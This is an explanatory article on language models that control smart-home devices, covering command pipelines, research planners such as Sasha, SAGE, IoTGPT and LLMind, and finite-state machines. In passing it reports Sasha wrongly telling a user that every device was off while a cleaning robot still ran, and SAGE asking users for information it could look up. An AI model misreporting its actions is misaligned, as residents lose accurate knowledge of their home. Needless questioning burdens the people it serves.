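# Language models that control smart homes and connected devices: planning, finite-state machines and who authorises actions

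## What is a home controlled by a language model?

In a home controlled by a language model (LLM), a program trained on text that produces text works out which commands to send to the lights, locks, heating, cameras and other networked devices. Engineers call such devices the Internet of Things (IoT). The model writes each command in a set format, and ordinary software turns that text into a signal to the device.

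Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and appliances, had passed one billion connected devices by September 2025, according to Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *MiCU*, a paper on the language model that now interprets commands in the company's home app. About 21.6 million of the app's users own five or more devices. Kök, Demirci and Özdemir (2024), in *When IoT Meet LLMs*, write that engineers are bringing in language models because people find connected devices awkward to deal with and because the devices produce large amounts of data in many forms.

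### The path of one command

Suppose someone in bed says "turn off the bedroom lamp". The home's hub, the software that keeps the list of devices and passes commands to them, is an open-source program called Home Assistant. Home Assistant's *Assist pipelines* divides the work into four stages: wake word detection, speech to text, intent recognition and text to speech. A small device with a microphone waits for a phrase such as "okay Nabu". After the software detects it, a speech recogniser converts the sound that follows into text. The hub then matches the text to an intent, a standard type of request ("turn off") with a target ("bedroom lamp"). According to Home Assistant, a separate part of the hub carries out the intent and returns a response, which a speech synthesiser reads aloud.

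The hub communicates with the lamp through an API, the fixed set of functions that other software can use to read or command a device. A lamp's API can be very small. Amazon's *Alexa.PowerController* interface, for example, has two commands, TurnOn and TurnOff, and neither takes any further values.

The same command takes a longer route with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, as Amazon's example of a kitchen light shows. Alexa interprets the speech and composes a message, called a directive, containing the operation, the device's identifier and information that authenticates the customer. It sends the directive to an add-on, which is code written by the light's maker or an independent developer and run on Amazon's servers. The add-on checks the authentication and contacts the maker's cloud service, which switches the light. Alexa then receives a message about the outcome and answers the user.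 If someone later presses the switch by hand, the maker's cloud service reports that too, so that the Alexa app shows the right state. Devices that support Matter, a shared connection standard, can instead receive the command within the home.

Google describes much the same path for its assistant, from the phone to Google's cloud, then to the developer's cloud, then to a hub or straight to the device. A single *action.devices.EXECUTE* message can change the colour and brightness of several lamps.

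Amazon requires the return message to mean that the device completed the action. But the lamp maker's add-on sends that message, so Alexa can say "OK" when the lamp hasn't changed if the maker's information about the lamp is wrong.

### What older systems could do

In older assistants, the stage that interprets the text matches it against templates. Home Assistant still includes a matcher of this kind, with a fixed list of mostly household commands. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* contrasts "Turn on the kitchen light", which the matcher can handle, with "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?", which names no action and no device.

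Xiaomi's earlier system compared the words of a request with the names of devices, rooms and functions. Han and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a desk lamp in "Bright mode". The user wants more light, but a system that matches names searches for a "Bright mode", which the lamp doesn't have. "Make the bedroom cozy" gives such a system even less to match, because it names a room but no device or function.

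Households use trigger-action rules for things that should happen when nobody is speaking. These are stored automations of the form "if this happens, do that". They are easy to start with, and Huang and Cakmak report in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* that existing rule systems have millions of users. They also draw a distinction between states and events that earlier work had neglected. A state, such as "the door is open", lasts for some time, while an event, such as "the door opens", is over in a moment. Someone who writes "if the door is open, turn on the hall light" may expect the light to go off when the door shuts, but the rule has no instruction to turn it off.

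Each rule works independently, and even experienced programmers find sets of rules difficult to write and reason about, according to *Toward user-centric feature composition for the Internet of Things* (2015). For example, one rule might lock the front door at eleven while another, written months earlier for a flatmate who works late, unlocks it at the same time. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they can leave the door unlocked while a resident sleeps.

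Reading the rules does not reliably expose such faults. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) sorted the faults into ten classes and showed ready-made rules, half of them faulty, to 153 people online. Most classes of fault made it harder for participants to predict what a rule would do. The finding predates language models in the home, but it is relevant to them because a resident who accepts a rule written by a model has to do the same kind of reading.

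### What the model adds

A language model does not need a template for each phrase. It receives the request and a description of the devices, their current state and what each can do, then produces the command that best fits the request. To add a function, an owner only has to describe it in plain language. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* tells owners to write a short paragraph on what a stored script does and when to use it. The model can then call the script.

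How much this helps depends on the model. Han and colleagues tested several systems on 9,000 hand-labelled requests from user logs. Xiaomi's name-matching system was right 66.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters, reached 73.1%, and MiCU, a far smaller model that the team had trained on household commands, reached 94.6%. GPT-4o-mini scored below the name-matching system. The larger GPT-4o also scored below it at picking the right action for a light, with 50.8% against 73.0%. These are a company's tests of its own product, but they suggest that most of the improvement came from training on household requests and little from general fluency.

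Many homes combine both methods. By default, Home Assistant tries its fixed list first and sends the model only the commands that the list cannot handle. The bedroom lamp in the example may therefore turn off without using a language model.

### Four jobs for a language model

The phrase "controlled by a language model" covers four arrangements, which differ in whether the model is running when the device operates.

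The simplest job for a language model in a home is choosing one command. MiCU takes a request and returns a device, an action and a value, such as a higher brightness for the desk lamp. In Xiaomi's service this takes 173 milliseconds on average. The model runs once, immediately before the device acts.

A model can also write a trigger-action rule. In a New York Times column republished by The Indian Express, a reviewer asked Alexa+, Amazon's newer assistant built on generative AI, to program his porch light to shut off at 10 p.m., and it created a routine that worked. The model isn't involved when the light shuts off. Software compares the clock with the stored rule, so any mistake in the rule repeats every night until somebody notices. However, a rule can itself call a model. In an example from Home Assistant, an automation sends a picture of a chicken coop to a model every five minutes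 and stores the number of birds. If another rule shut the coop door once all the birds were in, a model would have run shortly before the door moved.

Some requests need more than one command or one rule. The same reviewer asked Alexa+ to fade his bedroom light over an hour, but it switched the light off at once; Amazon said it was fixing a bug in dimming. A gradual fade needs many small steps with waits between them. A language model can handle this by writing a control script, a program that calls device APIs to carry out a task. Kök and colleagues describe LLMind, a research system in which the model writes such scripts in Python. The model writes the script before it starts, and the script may then run for an hour without a model unless a line in it calls one.

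The fourth job is to run as an agent, which means the language model calls tools in a loop and can receive the results. In sample code from Home Assistant, the program sends the request to the model, carries out the tool calls in the reply, adds the results to the conversation and sends everything back, for at most ten rounds. The loop ends earlier if no tool result is waiting for a response. Because the model runs before and after each device action, an agent that fails to switch on one lamp can detect the failure and try another. This requires informative results, so Home Assistant advises owners to end every script with a message of success or failure. Without one, the model may invent an outcome or treat the missing message as an error.

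One product often does several of these jobs. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) tested 55 direct commands, 32 trigger-action rules and 10 questions about devices. The difference in timing matters for safety because a person can inspect a rule or a script before it takes effect, whereas an agent chooses each action only after it has the result of the previous one.

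### Four terms for asking and permitting

Authentication means establishing who is speaking or sending a command. If someone in the hall asks for the front door to open, the system authenticates the speaker by establishing that the voice is the owner's and not a visitor's. Commercial systems often establish only whose account the command uses. An Alexa directive includes credentials that identify the customer whose Amazon and device-maker accounts are linked, so a guest who speaks to the device in the kitchen can trigger a message with the owner's credentials.

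Authorisation means establishing that a person or program is allowed to make a particular device perform a particular action at a particular time. A system may correctly recognise a twelve-year-old's voice and still not allow the child to turn on the oven.

Clarification is a question about what the user means. If someone says "turn off the lamp" in a room with two lamps, the system asks which one. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test for smart-home models, instructs the model to act if the context leaves only one possible device, function and value, and otherwise to reply with one clarifying sentence. The model must also not assume that a request applies to the whole house unless the user has said so.

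In a confirmation, the system states what it is about to do and waits for the resident to approve it. In Home Assistant, for example, a resident can say "It's dark", the model can ask whether to turn on some lights, and the resident can tell it to go ahead.

A yes to a confirmation request doesn't show that the speaker was entitled to agree, because a visitor can say yes as easily as an owner can. Google lets device makers ask for a PIN before a front door unlocks, which confirms the action and also checks that the speaker knows a secret.

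### Why a wrong action is worse than a wrong sentence

A wrong command can cause physical harm immediately, whereas a false sentence on a screen does so only if someone relies on it. The command might turn on a heater beneath drying laundry or close a garage door on someone standing under it. Some actions are also hard to undo. A resident can quickly switch a lamp back on, but locking a door doesn't help if a burglar has already come in.

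A home controlled by a language model also affects people who gave it no instructions. The New York Times reviewer had Alexa+ set up an alert for when his back door stayed open longer than 30 minutes. It worked when he tested it, but a few hours later the alarm sounded again with the door shut, just after his nanny had put his toddler down for a nap. Nobody was harmed, but neither the nanny nor the child had chosen the rule, and a mistake with the heating or a lock would have affected them too.

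Software for language models marks some actions as riskier than others. Home Assistant labels a tool "read only" if it changes nothing and "destructive" if it can change or remove something that already exists. If the tool's author hasn't declared either, Home Assistant assumes the worse case. The labels describe effects on the system's data and settings, and have no field for whether the device being controlled is a reading lamp or an electric heater.

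### The parties to a command

At least five parties can be involved in controlling the bedroom lamp. The speaker is anyone whose voice the microphone picks up. The account holder set up the devices, named them and linked the accounts. The assistant provider runs the speech recognition and usually the model. The hub passes on the command. The device maker supplies the lamp and often a cloud service that the lamp needs to respond.

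One person or company may fill several of these roles. Someone who lives alone is usually both speaker and account holder, and Amazon can provide both the assistant and the hub. The roles can also be divided among more parties. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes how a household can connect an outside application such as ChatGPT or Claude to its own hub, in which case the company behind the model has sold the household neither the hub nor the devices. Amazon also lets independent developers write add-ons, so the code that relays a command to the lamp may not come from the lamp's maker.

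A language model does not fix problems with connecting the devices it controls. The reviewer had to install a separate app and create an account for his light bulbs before Alexa+ could control them. His water leak detector stayed inactive for a day because the maker's verification email had not arrived.

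## How does a vague request become a list of device actions?

"Make the bedroom ready for sleep" names a room and a purpose but no device. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* uses this request to explain IoTGPT, a research system that works with Samsung's SmartThings hub. IoTGPT turns the request into three tasks: adjust the air conditioner's temperature, set the humidifier's level and dim the sleep light. To produce tasks like these, a system needs information about what is in the home, and it has to infer what the resident wants and choose the devices. It then has to set each device's values, put the commands in order and check the result.

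### The bedroom request, step by step

The model's information about the home comes from a device list in its prompt. *Sasha* (King, Yu and colleagues, 2023) calls this list a home template. It groups devices by room and gives each device's settings and the type of value each setting accepts. The model also uses device names to infer what the devices are for. If an owner names a smart plug "humidifier_plug", for example, the model can infer that the plug can help with dry air.

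The list in the prompt usually has to leave things out. The SmartThings documentation alone is 9.3 megabytes, so IoTGPT retrieves only the parts relevant to each task. Even with a list, a model can invent a device. For example, it may plan to adjust the bedroom blinds in a home that has no motorised blinds, probably because adjusting blinds is a common part of getting a bedroom ready.

Next the model has to interpret the goal. "Ready for sleep" could mean darker, cooler or quieter, depending on the person, and it could apply to tonight or every night. In a user study of IoTGPT, 15 participants tried to set up a standing rule with requests such as "Make the room comfortable for me to sleep at night". They also tried SAGE, an older system, which misread some of these requests as commands to carry out at once. A resident's bedroom would then be prepared that night but not on later nights. This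 misreading also explains why SAGE finished the harder tasks faster than the easy one.

A model can choose the wrong devices even when every device in its plan exists. King and colleagues gave GPT-4 the command "help me wind down", and its plan dimmed the lights in the living room and bedroom, turned off the lights in every other room, set the thermostat to 68°F, lowered the speaker's volume and switched off the television. People who rated the plan liked it, but it would leave anyone in the kitchen in the dark. IoTGPT can also add devices that nobody mentioned. For example, it may add "lock the windows" to the bedroom tasks if the household's history shows a strong preference for security.

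The model then needs a value for each setting. For the air conditioner, IoTGPT writes three commands (turn on, set the mode, set the temperature) and leaves the mode and temperature blank. It later fills them in from the resident's past choices, such as cooling at 20°C, or with a cautious default. At this step the model may choose a mode that the air conditioner doesn't have. A valid value can also be different from what the person wanted. One of King and colleagues' participants asked for a "cooler tone" from a reading lamp and got deep blue. When she said that was too cool, the lamp turned deep red, and after another complaint it turned pink.

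The order of commands matters because some depend on others. For example, an air conditioner may ignore a temperature setting that arrives before it is on. Coordinating the timing of several devices is harder. *SimuHome* (2025), a test of smart-home agents, found that models with extended reasoning could schedule actions around one future moment but struggled when two or more devices had to finish at the same time.

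IoTGPT first checks its commands by running them on simulated copies of the home's devices. If a command fails, the error message goes back to the model, which rewrites the faulty part, with a limit of three to five rounds. This can catch the missing blinds and the unsupported mode, which produce errors, but not the dark kitchen, because turning off a kitchen light is a valid command. Only a person can say that they didn't want the light off, so IoTGPT shows the resident the proposed commands before sending them to the real devices.

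### Sasha: a fixed sequence of stages

King and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin, began with a simple design that put the home template and the command into a single prompt. The model replied with new device settings or a trigger-action rule. They wrote 40 vague commands and tried each in three modelled homes, one with only lights and two with progressively more devices. Twenty people then rated GPT-4's plans, with five ratings for each plan.

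Raters were consistently satisfied with 47% of the plans and divided over another 40%. From their comments the researchers identified seven kinds of failure:

- acting on an irrelevant device when the home has nothing suitable
- missing a suitable device
- adding extra devices
- inventing a device
- choosing a doubtful setting
- choosing a poor sensor for a rule
- choosing a poor trigger value for a rule

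Raters most disliked responses in which the model acted even though the home had no suitable device. When told to stop cleaning after sunset in a home without a cleaning robot, GPT-4 planned to send the command to a smart speaker. One rater wrote, "The speaker doesn't clean." In homes that could meet the request, the most common failure was adding extra devices.

Sasha, the system that the team built in response, splits the work into five stages that always run in the same order:

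1. Clarifying: the model decides whether any device in the home could serve the goal. If none could, Sasha tells the user and asks for more information.
2. Filtering: the model selects the smallest relevant set of devices.
3. Planning: the model assigns settings to those devices, or writes a rule.
4. Execution: ordinary code converts the plan into API calls, without the model.
5. Feedback: the system describes what it did, and the user can ask for changes.

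The clarifying stage makes the biggest difference. Suppose a user in a home that has only lights says "I'm tired" and then "I could really use some coffee". Sasha refuses because the home has no coffee machine. Without the clarifying stage, the model turned on a light in the entry and explained that the light would create an energising atmosphere while the user got ready for coffee.

Sasha raised GPT-4's accuracy from 0.84 to 0.95 on the same 40 commands and three homes. King and colleagues define accuracy as 1 − (FP + FN), where FP is the share of commands on which the system acted although the home had no suitable type of device, and FN is the share on which it did nothing although the home had one. The gain came from refusing more of the commands that the home had no suitable device for, as FP fell from 0.16 to 0.01 while FN rose from zero to 0.04. This formula doesn't take into account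 which devices the system chose, so a plan that answers a request for warmth by switching on the television counts as accurate if the home also has a thermostat. The team measured the choice of devices with a separate relevance score, which runs from −1 (every device irrelevant) to 1 (every device relevant), and Sasha raised it only from 0.63 to 0.64.

The extra stages also took time. The average response went from 9.5 seconds to 14.8, and the slowest took 67.

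The team then invited seven people to a test home in a large laboratory, where a researcher typed in what they said. Over 198 commands, participants needed about three to reach a goal and gave corrective feedback on roughly a quarter of them. One participant asked Sasha to make sure that everything was off. Sasha replied that all devices were off, but the cleaning robot was still on. The model generates Sasha's description of its own actions, so users can't rely on it to check what the devices have done. Users also give feedback on a plan only after the devices have carried it out. This matters little with a lamp, but King and colleagues warn that false positives are a risk in homes with smart locks.

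### SAGE: the model chooses the next step

Sasha takes every request through the same stages, whether it is "turn on the lamp" or "save energy". In *SAGE*, by Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues (2023) at Samsung's AI centre in Montreal, the model instead decides after each step what to do next.

Each turn of the loop starts with a prompt that contains a description of the job, instructions for the available tools, the required reply format, the user's request and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with a short plan, the name of a tool and an input for that tool. The system adds the tool's output to the record, and the loop continues until the model chooses a special action that ends it. To turn on "the fancy light", for example, the model first calls a tool that looks up the light's identifier, and on the next turn it uses that identifier to call the tool that switches the light on.

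Some tools are agents with their own tools and prompts, so a request can produce a tree of prompts. Rivkin and colleagues chose this structure to keep each prompt short, because models follow instructions less reliably as prompts get longer. Their test home had only eight devices, yet a full description of the devices' states exceeded GPT-4's limit at the time of 8,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

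In a demonstration with real devices, the user said "Put the game on by the dresser". The model searched the stored preferences for the user's favourite team, found nothing and prompted the user for it. It then looked up the channel in a television schedule and passed the rest of the task to the device agent, which had to identify the television "by the dresser". SAGE does this using photographs the owner takes of each device during set-up. A separate model converts the words and the photographs into lists of numbers, and SAGE picks the device whose photograph most closely matches the words. Finally, the agent turned on that television and changed the channel.

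The loop also lets the model recover from some errors. If the model sends a command for a mode that the bedroom air conditioner lacks, the hub returns an error message, which is added to the next prompt. Rivkin and colleagues found that the model could often then correct its command.

SAGE handles standing requests by writing code. If a resident asks for the lights to come on when the television goes off, the model writes a small Python function that checks whether the television is off. Ordinary software runs the function every few seconds and, when the result changes from false to true, starts the model again with the command "Turn the lights on". This takes much less computation than running the model continuously, but the model doesn't choose the device commands until the television goes off, when the resident may be asleep or out.

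Rivkin and colleagues tested SAGE on 50 tasks with simulated devices, running each task three times. With GPT-4 it succeeded 75% of the time. *AIoT Smart Home via Autonomous LLM Agents*, a later version of the work by Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues, reports 76%. The better of two baselines reached about 30%. One was a single prompt and the other a cut-down Sasha. The team had removed Sasha's clarifying and feedback stages because the tests ran without people, and its triggers because the test software didn't support them. Neither baseline had access to the stored preferences or the photographs, which the researchers acknowledge put both at a disadvantage. The gap therefore shows the value of the whole set of tools, but is little evidence of whether a free loop plans better than a fixed sequence.

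With GPT-4, the system completed 76% of the 50 tasks on average, so about 12 failed per run, but only three failed in all three runs. Most failures were on tasks the system completed in at least one other run, even though the team had set the model to give its most repeatable output. A resident would find that the same request to prepare the bedroom works one day and fails the next. In two of the three tasks that always failed, the system misunderstood the request, and in the third it addressed the wrong compartment of a smart fridge.

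SAGE was also overcautious when given a tool for questioning the user, and asked for information that it could have looked up. The team rewrote the prompts to discourage this and switched the tool off for the tests, so the 76% does not include any benefit from asking questions.

### What later systems changed

IoTGPT's developers reran Sasha and SAGE with newer models on 97 tasks, most of them from the original test sets. They rebuilt Sasha from its published description and switched off user feedback for all systems. With GPT-4o, Sasha completed 49% of the tasks. SAGE did better than Sasha with three of the four models. Sasha did better with Gemini 3 Flash, because the stronger model made far fewer of the formatting errors that had hurt Sasha's results. SAGE was also the slowest and most expensive system. With GPT-4o, instructions took up to 151 seconds, and the request "If there is no one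 at home, save energy" cost as much as $4.20. IoTGPT divides a request into tasks, which helps prevent missed commands, and reuses earlier results, which reduces the delay.

A different problem arises when one sentence mixes possible and impossible instructions, such as "dim the lamp and close the blinds" in a room without motorised blinds. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (2026) describes how step-by-step agents can skip the remaining instructions or apply an instruction to the wrong device. It proposes analysing the whole request before any device acts, so that the system can ask about unclear preferences and reject instructions for devices that don't exist. Sasha's clarifying stage made a similar decision, but for the request as a whole.

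### AirAgent: one pass, with an explanation attached

Midea, a Chinese appliance maker, has built AirAgent, a planner for air conditioners and purifiers. *An Autonomous Agent Framework for Feature-Label Extraction from Device Dialogues* (Men, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models. One builds a profile of the household from what people say at home, including ordinary conversation. If someone mentions that their grandmother has a cold, the model records an elderly person with a cold, and it deletes the entry when someone says she has recovered. The other model combines this profile with indoor and outdoor sensor readings, the state of the device and advice on seasonal illness to plan up to 25 settings, so nobody in the bedroom example would need to ask for anything.

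The planning model produces a single stream of text, which special markers divide into an explanation and instructions that the device can carry out. The explanation covers the state of the room, the goals, the target values and the strategy. The instructions include the immediate settings, air-quality thresholds, how often to run functions such as sterilisation, and a short tip for the user. The thresholds are the reference values for closed-loop control, in which the measured result of each action determines the next, so the device can respond if carbon dioxide rises overnight.

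Midea calls this "semi-streaming" output and describes the explanation and the commands as simultaneous. That would shorten the wait, because the device could start before the explanation ended. But in the detailed description the commands come after the reasoning, and Men and colleagues report no measurement of a device starting early, so the speed benefit is unproven. They do show that software can separate text for people from commands for machines as the output arrives.

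Midea's own testers passed 94.9% of AirAgent's plans, against 40% of an unnamed competitor's. AirAgent's plans took 4.5 seconds on average. Men and colleagues don't state how many cases they tested, and their abstract gives a different figure, up to 92.5% accuracy. The scoring also favours action, as it deducts two points out of ten for running the steriliser when nobody is ill, but all ten for failing to run it when somebody is. Failures to switch it on were still the largest source of lost points. Contradictory plans came next, such as setting a temperature for fan-only mode or cooling a room that needed heat. These are the same kinds of error as the unsupported mode in the bedroom, even though the model's maker had trained it for this one type of appliance.

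### Choosing between a sequence, a loop and a script

The model plans in several calls in both Sasha, which follows a fixed sequence, and SAGE, which runs a free loop. In the third approach, used by LLMind, the model writes a control script. A complete script can still be wrong. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) tested SMART-LLM, a planner that writes Python, in two scenes of a simulated household. It produced code every time with both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the code achieved its goal in 80% of runs with GPT-5 and only 5 to 10% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The test comes from the developers of a competing method, which uses repeated rounds of feedback and takes longer.

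| | Fixed sequence | Free loop | Written script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Three in Sasha, plus one for each correction | At least one per action, with no fixed total | One or more to write it, none while it runs unless the script calls a model |
| Measured delay | 14.8 seconds on average (Sasha, GPT-4) | Up to 151 seconds (SAGE, GPT-4o) | 27 to 110 seconds to write (SMART-LLM) |
| What a person can inspect beforehand | The chosen devices and the full plan, if the system pauses before acting | The first steps only, since later ones depend on results | The entire program, if the person can read code |
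| Response to a change | Waits for the user to complain | Can choose a new action after each result | Only what the program provides for |

The delays come from different models and tasks, so they give only a rough idea of scale and can't be used to rank the designs. All of them are long for someone waiting for a light to turn on.

Suppose the bedroom air conditioner goes offline after the light has dimmed. Sasha has already made its plan and has no stage for detecting the fault, so the resident has to report it. A loop receives the error and can try a fan, while a script switches to the fan only if the model included that fallback when writing it.

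The main reason to use a loop seems to be its ability to react. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) compared single calls with two kinds of loop in Home Assistant. One loop alternated reasoning, action and observation, as SAGE does. The other added a second model that looked for repeated errors, and the agent kept up to three written notes on how to change its approach. On difficult requests involving several devices, the loops added little once the researchers had tuned the models on sample requests. The loops showed more promise on a small set of failures, such as power cuts, lost connections and conflicting sensor readings. Most requests to prepare a bedroom involve no such failure, so a system could use a short fixed plan by default and start a loop only when a device reports an error.

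## What does the finite-state machine add?

A language model that writes a control script may put the right steps in the right order but leave out what should happen when something interrupts them. In LLMind, the research system that writes control scripts in Python, the model first describes the task as a finite-state machine (FSM) before writing the code. An FSM is a limited set of states and the events that move a process from one state to another. *RealEmbedBench* (2026), a test of how well language models write device software that reacts to events, describes FSMs as a basic way of organising such software.

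### The parts of a finite-state machine

Formally, a finite-state machine has five parts, M = (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F):

- Q is a finite set of states.
- Σ is a finite set of events.
- δ: Q × Σ → Q is the transition function, which takes the current state and an event and gives the next state.
- q₀, a member of Q, is the start state.
- F, a subset of Q, is the set of end states.

The machine is always in exactly one state. Its next state depends only on the current state and the event that arrives, so the same event can have no effect in one state and a large effect in another.

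A machine with only these five parts has no outputs, which in a home are the device commands. *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0* (2026) includes outputs by writing each transition as (s, x, y, s′), meaning that in state s the input x produces the output y and moves the machine to state s′.

A transition can also have a guard, a condition that must hold before the machine may take it. *Turnslide* (2026), a method for generating example conversations in which a model calls tools, illustrates this with a car. The guard on the command that starts the engine requires locked doors and a pressed brake pedal, so no path through the machine starts the engine without them.

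### Leaving home as a state machine

Suppose a resident says "when the last person leaves, close the windows, lock the door and lower the heating". A machine for this request needs a start state ("Occupied"), an end state ("Away") and one state for each job in between. The table gives the next state for each combination of state and event, with a dash where the request doesn't specify one.

| Current state | Last person leaves | Windows closed | Door locked | Heating lowered | Someone returns |
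|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied | Closing windows | – | – | – | – |
| Closing windows | – | Locking door | – | – | – |
| Locking door | – | – | Lowering heating | – | – |
| Lowering heating | – | – | – | Away | – |

Each of the first three transitions also sends a command. For example, when the windows report that they have closed, the machine sends the lock command and moves to "Locking door". In the four-part notation, this transition is (Closing windows, windows closed, lock the door, Locking door).

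With three separate trigger-action rules that all start when the last person leaves, the door might lock while a window is still open. The state machine prevents this by waiting for the windows to close before it locks the door. But if a window jams, the "windows closed" event never arrives, so the machine stays in "Closing windows" and the front door stays unlocked all day. To avoid this, a designer can add a time limit as another event. For example, after two minutes the machine could lock the door anyway and send the resident a warning.

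### Someone comes back while the door is locking

The last column of the table is empty because the request doesn't mention anyone coming back. Suppose a resident returns for her phone while the bolt is moving. The machine is in "Locking door", the event is "someone returns", and δ gives no next state for that pair.

When an event has no transition, what the program does depends on how the programmer or the model wrote it. If it ignores the event, the lock soon reports that the door is locked, the machine lowers the heating and the process ends in "Away" with the resident in the hall. If she was still on the doorstep, she is locked out. If the program stops with an error, the door may be locked but the heating stays high.

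Simply sending the machine back to "Occupied" wouldn't stop the bolt, so the door would finish locking while the software recorded an ordinary occupied home. A better repair adds a state called "Unlocking door", in which the machine sends the lock an unlock command and waits for confirmation. The new state needs its own decisions, such as what to do if the resident leaves again before the door has unlocked. The transition also needs a guard, because a motion sensor on the doorstep can't distinguish a resident from a burglar.

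The full table has 20 combinations, and the resident's sentence covers four of them. Most of the other 16 are harmless. For example, if the door reports that it is locked while the home is occupied, somebody has probably just turned the key. A designer still has to consider each combination to know which are harmless.

*Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) describes simulated appliances as state machines, some of which have an "Error" state for dangerous or invalid operations. If an agent opens the lid of a running appliance, the appliance enters this state and then resets to its starting state. This works well in a simulation, where a reset also restores the appliance, but resetting the software in a real home wouldn't reopen a window or withdraw a bolt.

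A machine can also have too many transitions. *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0* calls a transition uncertain if another transition starts from the same state with the same input. If "someone returns" led from one state to both "Unlocking door" and "Lowering heating", the machine wouldn't specify which transition to take. Ordinary code can find both faults by counting the transitions for each pair of state and event. A count of zero means a transition may be missing, and a count above one means the transitions conflict.

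### How LLMind turns a request into Python

*LLMind* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with five components: a user interface, a language model, a coordinator, a set of AI modules and the devices. The team, based mainly at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, used the messaging service WeChat as the interface. The system's prompt gives the language model the role of a remote housekeeper with assistants in the employer's house.

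The language model writes scripts but never contacts a device directly. The coordinator, which is ordinary software on a local server, runs the scripts. It also stores the information used in the model's prompts, including the list of devices and their locations, descriptions of their APIs, the chat history and error reports from earlier scripts. It keeps an experience archive of scripts that worked and searches it before prompting the model for a new one.

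The AI modules do specialised work that general language models did poorly at the time. In the demonstrations, one module found people and objects in camera images and another recognised faces. A script can call a module the same way it calls a device, so it can send a robot to different places depending on the result of face recognition.

If the archive has no suitable script, LLMind begins with context expansion, which adds stored facts about the home to the request. If someone asks for an iced Coke, for example, the system adds that the Coke is in the refrigerator and that the refrigerator is in the corner of the kitchen. For the leaving-home request, it could add which windows have motors and which lock is on the front door.

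Context expansion makes the request more precise but also longer. Cui and colleagues argue that models are unreliable when they convert a long description directly into complex code, citing a 2023 article in the magazine *InfoWorld*. LLMind therefore has the model write an FSM from the expanded description and the API information. Each state is a subtask, and transitions connect the states. The API information keeps the model from splitting a job into ten states when the device has a single function for it.

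The model then turns the FSM into Python in three sub-phases:

1. It writes the code for what happens in each state, using the FSM and the API descriptions. For the leaving-home machine, this would include the commands that close the windows and lock the door.
2. It writes the code for the transitions, with examples of how to write state transitions in Python. This code would wait for the windows to report that they have closed before the script moves on to the lock.
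3. It merges the two parts into one script, using the FSM, the code from the earlier sub-phases and further reference code.

For each new request, the model must thus write at least one FSM and three pieces of code. Each is smaller than a complete script written in one attempt. Dividing the work also creates more places for errors. For example, a state missing from the FSM will probably be missing from all the code that follows.

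Before LLMind relies on a new script, it checks for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, and hardware problems, such as an offline lock. If the script fails, the coordinator adds the error to the context and the model writes another version. After more than three failed attempts, the system stops and reports the error to the user.

These checks can't find the missing transition in the leaving-home machine, because the script would be valid Python, every device would be online, and the program would run without an error on any day when nobody came back early. Retrying can also leave the home in a mixed state. If the thermostat call fails after the windows close and the door locks, those two actions will still be in effect when the model starts on a new script. Cui and colleagues don't describe any step that reverses them.

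### The check-in demonstration

In the main demonstration, guests have arrived at a party and the user asks the system to count and identify the people in the room. The room has three cameras. Two are in corners about two metres above the ground, and the third is on top of a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that can plan its own route around obstacles.

The model first replies to the user, in its role as housekeeper, that it will gather the information. The coordinator then prompts the model to state whether it needs assistance. A "Yes" in the reply means the user has asked for something the devices might do, and a "No" means the message was only conversation. After a "Yes", the coordinator prompts the model to repeat the instruction in as few words as possible, and the model shortens it to "Count people in room, identify them." The coordinator searches the archive for similar requests, finds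 none and has the model write a script.

The script uses the fixed cameras to find the people and passes their faces to the recognition module. If the module can't identify someone because the image is too coarse or shows only part of the face, the robot drives to that person and takes a closer photograph. The script then lists known and unknown people separately. In the demonstration, the coordinator reported five people, named three as Mike, Ada and Joe, and gave the coordinates of the two it couldn't identify. The model turned this report into a reply to the user.

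The FSM makes the decision about unclear faces easy to see. If the system recognises a face, it adds a name to the list. Otherwise it enters a different state, in which the robot moves. A simple list of steps could easily omit that branch. The robot drives to where a camera last detected the person, but party guests walk around, and Cui and colleagues mention no transition for a guest who has moved by the time it arrives. There is a similar gap when a resident returns while the door is locking.

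The demonstration shows that the parts of the system can work together, from a chat message to a moving robot, but not how often they do. Cui and colleagues write that their FSM method significantly improves accuracy and success rates, but they report only this demonstration and a second one, in which the system adjusted internet speeds for a family. They give no measured success rate for either and don't compare scripts written through an FSM with scripts written directly from the request.

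Such a comparison would be fairly simple. Researchers would give the same model the same household requests with and without the FSM stage, then count how many scripts had the intended effect, including when something interrupted them. *RealEmbedBench* tests the skills involved separately. One of its tasks is to produce a state machine diagram from a description in ordinary language, and another is to write code directly from the description.

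### LLMind 2.0: each device writes its own code

*LLMind 2.0* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from much of the same team, addresses a problem with the original design. In the first LLMind, one central model writes the code for every device, so its prompt has to contain programming instructions for all of them. These instructions get longer with each new device, and manufacturers may use different functions or even different programming languages.

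In LLMind 2.0, the coordinator is still a large model, GPT-4, but it writes subtasks in ordinary language. In one published example, the subtask is to switch a device to another Wi-Fi network. For the leaving-home request, the coordinator could send "lock the front door" to the lock and "set the temperature to 16" to the thermostat. Each device has an agent with small language models that turn the sentence into code for that device. The coordinator needs only a short description of what each device can do, while the full programming guide stays with the device.

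The device agent works in three steps:

1. It matches the subtask to an API function. As SAGE does with words and photographs, software turns the subtask and each function's description into lists of numbers, called vectors, and picks the closest match. The measure is cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction.
2. A small model extracts the values that the function needs. From "Set the AC temperature to 26 and adjust the fan speed to level 2", it should extract 26 and 2, in that order.
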